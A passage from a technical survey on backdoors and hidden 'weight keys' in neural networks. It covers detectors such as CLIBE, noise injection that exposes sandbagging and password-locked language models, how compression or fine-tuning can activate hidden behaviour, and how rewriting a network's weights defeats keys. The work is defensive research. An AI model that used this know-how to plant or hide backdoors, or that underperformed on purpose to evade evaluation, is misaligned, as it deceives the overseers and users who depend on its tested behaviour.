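Some detectors change the model's weights. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this for text classifiers whose trigger is a style or sentence structure rather than a fixed word. Such triggers are hard to reconstruct because two triggered sentences may have no words in common, so CLIBE looks for a weight change that activates the backdoor on ordinary text.

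For each pair of classes, CLIBE takes a few sentences that the model assigns to one class and adjusts the weights of one attention layer until the model assigns them to the other, the target class. It limits how far the weights can move relative to their original values. It then runs the changed model on other sentences from the first class and measures the difference between the target's score and the highest other score. In a backdoored model, the few examples tend to activate units that already recognise the trigger, so the other sentences also move to the target class, with similar score differences. CLIBE measures how spread out these differences are and flags the model if the spread for any pair of classes falls below a threshold.

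Zeng and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified two-layer classifier, in which a score of −1 stands for one class and 1 for the other. If the classifier has a backdoor, some small relative change to the weights raises the scores of nearly all inputs in the first class to near 1. In a clean classifier, nearly all of those scores stay below about −0.5 under any change of the same relative size.

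In *CLIBE*, presented at the security conference NDSS, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested their detector on 1,544 backdoored and 960 clean models. Its average F1 score was above 0.90 and its average AUC above 0.95. For backdoors that work on sentences from any class, the average F1 was above 0.95 and the average AUC above 0.98. F1 combines the share of flagged models that have a backdoor with the share of backdoored models that the detector flags. AUC is the probability that the detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one.

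The detector also withstood three attempts to evade it. In one, the attacker restored the clean weights in the layer that CLIBE adjusts, which didn't help because the other layers still contained the backdoor. Zeng and colleagues then scanned 49 popular models on the sharing platform Hugging Face and found one that probably had a backdoor. They extended the method to text generators modified to produce toxic language, but they say extending it to generators that always respond to a trigger with the same text would be difficult.

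All of these backdoors were already active and needed only a trigger in the input. CLIBE might still work on a locked network that contains units for recognising the trigger, although training may have weakened their effect on the target label. There is no known test of CLIBE on a network with a weight key.

### Noise and further training

Random weight changes can also reveal something a model hides. Tice and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, studied models that perform below their real ability. Some did so because the prompt told them to. Others were password-locked, meaning they had been trained to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. The password is an input trigger, but here it reveals the good behaviour.

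The researchers added random noise to the weights, raising its standard deviation from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, and repeated this with only five noise vectors. Performance rose consistently in models prompted to underperform. Even with a single noise vector, the improvement was usually larger than any they saw in the same model without such a prompt. This happened in 61% of trials for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and in all trials for a fine-tuned Mistral model with 7 billion. Noise also improved the password-locked models, but never when the prompt contained the password, which suggests that it undid the suppression rather than adding ability. They found no consistent rule for how much noise a given model and test need.

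Five random vectors are enough, even though a random direction in 1,000 dimensions is almost never close to a key, because the noise doesn't have to match a key. If some extra mechanism suppresses a model's ability, many different weight changes may damage the mechanism before they damage the ability. A locked network of Fu and Li's kind already performs well on ordinary images, so noise has no suppressed performance to restore. The noise would have to switch on a dormant behaviour, and the searcher would have to send the right trigger to notice it.

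Further training is a more directed way to recover a hidden ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned password-locked language models on a few high-quality demonstrations, which was often enough to restore the hidden ability without the password. This sometimes restored other abilities too, even ones locked with a different password. Reinforcement learning also often worked when they could score answers but had no demonstrations.

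This is consistent with Fu and Li's fine-tuning test, which left most keys working, because that test used only clean images with ordinary labels. Greenblatt and colleagues trained on examples of the ability they wanted to recover. A defender can write such examples for mathematics or programming, where they know what a good answer looks like, but not for an arbitrary label attached to an unknown patch of pixels.

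## How much the existence claim should count for a defender

In this section, a defender is anyone who has to decide whether to use a network that somebody else trained. A search for a key may fail even when one exists, so the defender has to judge how likely a key is, and can take precautions that work without finding it.

### Evidence that is the same for every network

Call a network *prepared* if somebody trained or built it with a particular key in view, and *clean* if nobody did. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a piece of evidence on the odds that a network is prepared:

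odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the network is prepared, divided by its probability if the network is clean.

The repaired parameter-space theorem is a mathematical result, so it is true whether this network is prepared or clean. Its probability is 1 in both cases, which makes the likelihood ratio 1. A defender who put the chance of a key at 1% before reading the proof should still put it at 1% afterwards.

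The proof matters to someone who thought weight keys were impossible, because they now need a starting probability above zero. But the theorem doesn't determine that probability, which depends on how many people want to plant a key, are able to, and do it. Nobody seems to have measured this. Zeng and colleagues scanned popular models for backdoors with input triggers, not for weight keys.

The theorem does undermine the argument that a network can't have a weight key if its architecture is familiar and it has behaved well in every test. The corollary for a fixed key lets a designer choose the locked behaviour freely, so a locked network can pass any test of its outputs that a clean network passes. Passing is then about as likely in either case, and the likelihood ratio is again close to 1. A familiar architecture isn't evidence against a key either, since a key changes the weights, not the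 architecture. Good test results are still useful evidence, but only about the network with its current weights.

### False alarms

Evidence about whether a particular network is prepared has to come from something that differs between prepared and clean networks, such as a detector's result. Suppose that 1% of networks are prepared, and that a test flags 90% of the prepared networks and 50% of the clean ones. Out of 10,000 networks, the test flags 90 of the 100 prepared ones and 4,950 of the 9,900 clean ones. So 90 of the 5,040 flagged networks are prepared, or about 1.8%.

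A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so it hardly changes the odds. The ratio would have to be 99 for a flag to raise the probability of a key to 50%. To reach that ratio, a test that catches 90% of prepared networks could flag at most about 0.9% of clean ones. To show this with 95% confidence, the defender would have to test about 330 clean networks and get no flags.

The 50% in this example is not far-fetched. When Fu and colleagues ran three trigger searches on 50 clean and 50 locked digit classifiers, they also counted flags at a looser threshold than the usual one:

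| Type of network | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | Third method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 22 of 50 | 37 of 50 | 24 of 50 |
| Locked | 12 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 31 of 50 |

The comparison slightly disadvantages the searches, which also had to identify the right target class in a locked network. Even so, a defender could learn almost nothing from a flag at this threshold.

At the usual threshold, none of the searches flagged a clean network, and the third method flagged 14 of the 50 locked ones. However, zero false alarms in 50 trials is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 5.8%. If that were the true rate and the method caught 28% of locked networks, a flag would raise a 1% starting probability that a network is locked to only 4.6%.

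### Clean networks also have harmful weight changes nearby

Clean networks also have small weight changes that make them misbehave, so a defender who instead searches for the key itself and treats any such change as a sign of preparation could flag a clean network.

Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, trained text classifiers normally, then searched for nearby weights that would give them a backdoor. No weight could move by more than a fixed limit. The trigger was an extra word at the start of a sentence. Each task had two classes, so a network that ignored the trigger would give the attacker's chosen label about half the time.

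When each weight could change by at most 0.001, the chosen label appeared on only 52% to 59% of triggered sentences. With a limit of 0.01, it appeared on at least 92% in all six combinations of two network types and three datasets. In one combination, a network that separates subjective from objective sentences, the norm of the change was 0.47% of the norm of the original weights. The change worked on every triggered sentence and did not reduce accuracy on ordinary sentences. On movie reviews, a change of 0.54% worked on 92.5% of triggered sentences, but accuracy on ordinary ones fell from 80.0% to 75.8%.

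Nobody had prepared any of these networks, yet a test that checks only whether some small change can create a backdoor would have flagged all of them, so its likelihood ratio would be about 1.

The size of the change could still be informative if a prepared network needs an unusually small one. To find out what is usual, the defender needs clean reference networks. Suppose they train 99 of these in the same way as the suspect, run the same search on all 100 networks, and find that the suspect needs the smallest change. If the suspect is clean, each network is equally likely to need the smallest change, so the chance of this result is 1%. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most 100, and a starting probability of 1% that the suspect was prepared can rise to about 50%. With nine reference networks, the ratio is at most 10 and the probability can rise to only about 9%.

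The reference networks have to match the suspect network in architecture and training data. They must also have the same scale, because rescaling the units changes the absolute size of a key without changing the function. Training 99 copies is easy for a digit classifier but infeasible for a large language model, and it is impossible without the training data.

### Who could use a key

Fu and Li consider an attack with a weight key unlikely because it needs access both in training and after deployment.

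Another reason for doubt is that someone with this much access often doesn't need a key. A company that trains and runs a network can switch to a different one whenever it likes, and so can an intruder who can overwrite the whole file. Neither gains much from hiding a behaviour in the first network.

A short key can still require a large change to the network. In the method of Guo and colleagues, the key encodes a permutation of the network's parameters, and using it rearranges weights throughout the network. That may help somebody carry a secret network past an inspection. It is little use for changing a network that is already running, because anyone able to move all the weights could write in new ones.

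Preparation is most valuable to an attacker who can change only a few weights. A network the size of VGG-16 takes up about 552 million bytes in 32-bit format, while a key of five weights takes 20 bytes for the values and about 18 for their positions. Fu and colleagues cite earlier attacks that flip individual bits in memory, where the attacker has to use the network as it is. An attacker who has also influenced the training can decide in advance which few weights will matter. The changes that Garg and colleagues found needed no preparation, but they could involve every weight.

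Access during both training and deployment may also be more common than Fu and Li suggest. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model by sending weight updates to a central server, which combines them. Garg and colleagues note that a malicious participant could use these updates to insert a backdoor. Such a participant can influence the weights repeatedly without controlling the whole network, though other participants' updates may partly cancel the malicious ones.

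### Routine weight changes

In some cases the attacker needs no access after training, because the user changes the weights. Users often prune a network or *quantise* it (store its weights with fewer bits) to reduce the computing resources it needs. The difference between the old and new weights then acts as the key. Earlier researchers had shown that quantisation and pruning can activate hidden behaviour, and Evans and Tanner show that low-rank compression can too.

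Low-rank compression writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices and discards the weakest. Each simple matrix has the form σuvᵀ, where u and v are lists of norm 1 and σ measures its strength. Suppose the last layer receives the activations z, and the network currently prefers class t to class p. Discarding one such matrix reduces the lead of t over p by

σ · (u_t − u_p) · (v · z)

where u_t and u_p are the entries of u for the two classes, and v · z measures how strongly the activations point in the direction v. With σ = 0.5, u_t − u_p = 1.2 and v · z = 5, the lead falls by 3. If it was 2.5, the label changes. A weak component can therefore decide the label of some inputs, even though it contributes little to the matrix as a whole.

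Fine-tuning may have a similar effect. Fu and colleagues mention "hibernated" backdoors, which become active when the user trains the network further on their own device.

These examples weaken Fu and Li's argument about access, but users know when they are about to compress or fine-tune a network, so they can test it afterwards. The earlier difficulty was that a tester sees only f(x; θ) and never f(x; θ + δ). Here the user has applied δ and can run the changed network on as many inputs as they like. Ordinary tests can reveal hidden behaviour that affects ordinary inputs. If the behaviour also needs an input trigger, it is now an ordinary backdoor, which existing detectors look for. The tests need to be run after the last weight change.

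This is harder when the people who test a network aren't the ones who compress it. A safety test of the original network doesn't cover a compressed copy that somebody else publishes later. An attacker can also present a malicious network as a routine version of a good one. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (Wood and Stringer, 2026) describes suppliers who claim their file is a fine-tuned or quantised version of a trusted model. Garg and colleagues add that rounding errors could conceal deliberate changes to the weights.

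Rounding is a poor way to hide a weight change if the defender has the original weights and the conversion follows a fixed published procedure, because the defender can repeat the conversion and compare the results bit by bit. The defender can check fine-tuning this way only if the supplier also provides the data, the code and the random seeds, and even then the hardware may introduce small differences.

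### Integrity checks and provenance

The simplest protection against a weight key is to check that nobody has changed the weights. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often of 256 bits. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to produce two different files with the same string. The defender records the hash of the network they have tested, then recomputes it before each use and compares the two. Even the smallest change to a single weight gives a different hash, so the check catches sparse and small keys as reliably as large ones, and the defender doesn't need to know anything about the key.

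The check has to cover the weights the computer is using. If somebody alters the copy in memory, the file on disk keeps its old hash. The reference hash also needs protection, or an intruder could replace it along with the weights.

Approximate comparisons are less reliable. *Find the Lady* (De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues, 2023) compares units by the cosine similarity of their weights, which ignores scale. It shows an altered network that no longer detects a pedestrian, although every unit still has a similarity of exactly 1 to the original. To address this, the paper also compares the norms of the weights.

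If the comparisons allow any error, a sparse key may pass both. Suppose a unit's weights have norm 1, and the key adds 0.01 to a weight that was zero. The cosine similarity is then 0.99995, and the norm rises by 0.005%. If a large gain follows this unit, the output could still change completely, though a hash of the weights would detect the edit.

However, a hash can't show that the network was clean when the defender first received it. To judge that, the defender needs to know the network's provenance, meaning who trained it, with what data and code, and who has handled the file since. Provenance can change the odds because, unlike the theorem, it differs from one network to another. If a well-documented source reduces the starting probability from 1% to 0.01%, the test in the earlier example raises it to only 0.018%.

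Wood and Stringer warn that malicious suppliers on model-sharing platforms are largely indistinguishable from honest ones, and that some imitate trusted organisations. A digital signature helps against imitation because it shows that the file came from whoever holds the signing key, but not if the real supplier prepared the network. The defender would need evidence about the training to rule that out.

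### Rewriting the network

A defender can also rewrite the parameters so that the network computes the same function but a fixed key no longer works. One simple way is to reorder the units in a hidden layer, moving each unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together. Another simple way is to rescale individual ReLU units, as in the discussion of key size.

In the seven-parameter network from the first section, let h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 1). The key adds −1 to the sixth parameter, the outgoing weight of the second unit, which changes the output from h₁ − h₂ to h₁ − 2h₂.

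After the defender swaps the two units, the parameters are (1, 1, −1, 0, −1, 1, 0) and the output is unchanged. But the sixth parameter is now the outgoing weight of the old first unit. Applying the key changes that weight from 1 to 0, so the output becomes −h₂.

If the defender instead rescales the second unit by α = 0.01, which divides its outgoing weight by 0.01, that weight becomes −100. The key changes this to −101, which makes the output h₁ − 1.01h₂. The results at two inputs are:

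| Version | No key, x = 0.5 | No key, x = 3 | With key, x = 0.5 | With key, x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as delivered | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| units swapped | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| second unit rescaled | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.98 |

After the swap, the key damages the network's ordinary behaviour at x = 0.5, so a tester would be more likely to notice it. After the rescaling, the key has almost no effect.

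Both results follow from one equation. Let T be a rewriting that preserves the function for every setting of the parameters, so that f(x; Tθ) = f(x; θ). Reordering and rescaling are both linear operations on the list of parameters, which means that

f(x; Tθ + δ) = f(x; T(θ + T⁻¹δ)) = f(x; θ + T⁻¹δ)

Adding the old key to the rewritten network therefore has the same effect as adding a different key, T⁻¹δ, to the original.

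A large layer can be rewritten in a great many ways. The units of a 128-unit layer, for example, have about 4 × 10^215 possible orders. If the defender randomly reorders the units in the layers on both sides of a single keyed weight, that weight has a 1 in 16,384 chance of ending up in its old position. For a dense random key like those of Fu and Li, reordering in effect produces another random key, and all 100 of the random keys they tried failed their ownership test. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because a network can fail the test by mislabelling ordinary images and still respond to the trigger. No known experiment has tested the defence directly by rewriting a locked network and then adding its key.

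Some keys still work after the defender reorders the units in a layer. If δ adds the same number to every bias in the layer, reordering doesn't affect it, so the defender has to rescale the units by different factors.

### What rewriting does in large models

Wood and Stringer reordered the weights of language models to destroy files, such as malware, hidden in them. Such a file is readable only if each piece is where the extraction program looks for it. An earlier method moved about 60% of a language model's weights. Wood and Stringer moved all of them by also reordering the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, using the same new order throughout the model.

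Wood and Stringer also required every item to change its position. In the small model TinyLlama, the earlier method could rearrange each layer's attention weights only as four whole blocks. A random order leaves a given block in place in 6 of 24 cases, so a small hidden file inside that block survives a quarter of the time. A small weight key in one block would have the same chance of staying aligned. When they excluded orders that left any block in place, the hidden files were unreadable in every trial.

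The rewritten models don't give exactly the same outputs, because a computer rounds after each addition and the order of the additions has changed. In TinyLlama, with 16-bit numbers, the most likely next token stayed the same at about 98.7% of positions. All three mild quantisation methods used for comparison changed the outputs more than this, and the difference caused by rounding disappears as the precision increases. Rescaling by powers of two avoids this difference, since it normally changes only the exponents of the stored numbers.

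Wei, Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Disrupting Model Merging*, tested how rewriting a model affects weight changes from outside. People often combine several fine-tuned versions of a model by adding up their differences from the common original. To prevent this, a model's owners can reorder its units and rescale its attention heads. In a test with seven image-classification tasks, this reduced the combined model's accuracy from 84.13% to 7.12%, although the protected model still worked normally on its own.

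This is good evidence that weight changes made for one arrangement of the units can fail badly in another. But combining models is a harsher test than adding a small key, because it mixes two incompatible arrangements of nearly all the rewritten weights.

### An attacker who can realign the key

Someone who knows T can defeat the rewriting by adding Tδ instead of δ. By the equation above, f(x; Tθ + Tδ) = f(x; θ + δ), so the hidden behaviour returns in full. In the two-unit example, they would add −1 to the fifth parameter after the swap, or −100 to the sixth after the rescaling.

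The defender can keep T secret, but an attacker may be able to work it out by comparing the rewritten weights with the original ones. Wei and colleagues tried this by searching for the order and scale that brought the protected model closest to the public model it came from, which restored the combined accuracy to 80.32%. Setting a random 10% of the protected weights to zero reduced the recovered accuracy to 64.35% and lowered the protected model's own accuracy by about one percentage point.

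Much of the research on realignment comes from white-box watermarking, where the owner puts a mark in the weights and later reads it from known positions. A thief rewrites the network, and the owner tries to undo the changes. Li, Wang and Zhu (2021), in *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment*, observed that reordering the units makes such marks unreadable, and restored the marks by putting the units back in order. De Sousa Trias and colleagues match each unit to the original unit with the most similar weights. After randomly reordering one layer and then fine-tuning, they recovered the order completely in all nine network architectures they tested. After rounding the weights to 4 bits, they did so in seven of the nine, although several of those networks no longer worked.

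More elaborate rewriting hasn't hidden watermarks permanently. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (2023) changed the structure of networks without changing their function, which stopped the usual procedures from finding the watermark. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) then developed a method, in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, that identifies added dummy units and restores a standard layout. They report a 100% success rate, even against combinations of dummy units, reordering and rescaling.

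Units can also be recognised by what they do. *MeMark* (2026), a watermark for networks whose units communicate in pulses, survives reordering because its owner can pair up units that respond similarly. At most 3.1% of the watermark's bits were wrong after reordering combined with fine-tuning, pruning and a further stress test. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) aligns the coordinates of two different pretrained models so that a weight change made for one can be used in the other. An attacker might be able to adapt a key in a similar way.

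All these methods require access to the rewritten network, usually to its weights. Whoever prepared the network already has the original, so if they can also read the defender's copy, rewriting probably only delays them. Rewriting protects much better against someone who can change a few weights but can't read the rest, which is also when a prepared network is most useful to an attacker. The defender should therefore keep the rewritten weights private and rewrite each copy differently, so that a key realigned for one copy won't work on another. The hidden behaviour stays in every copy, because a rewriting that preserves the function for all parameter settings also preserves what the network would do after the right weight change.
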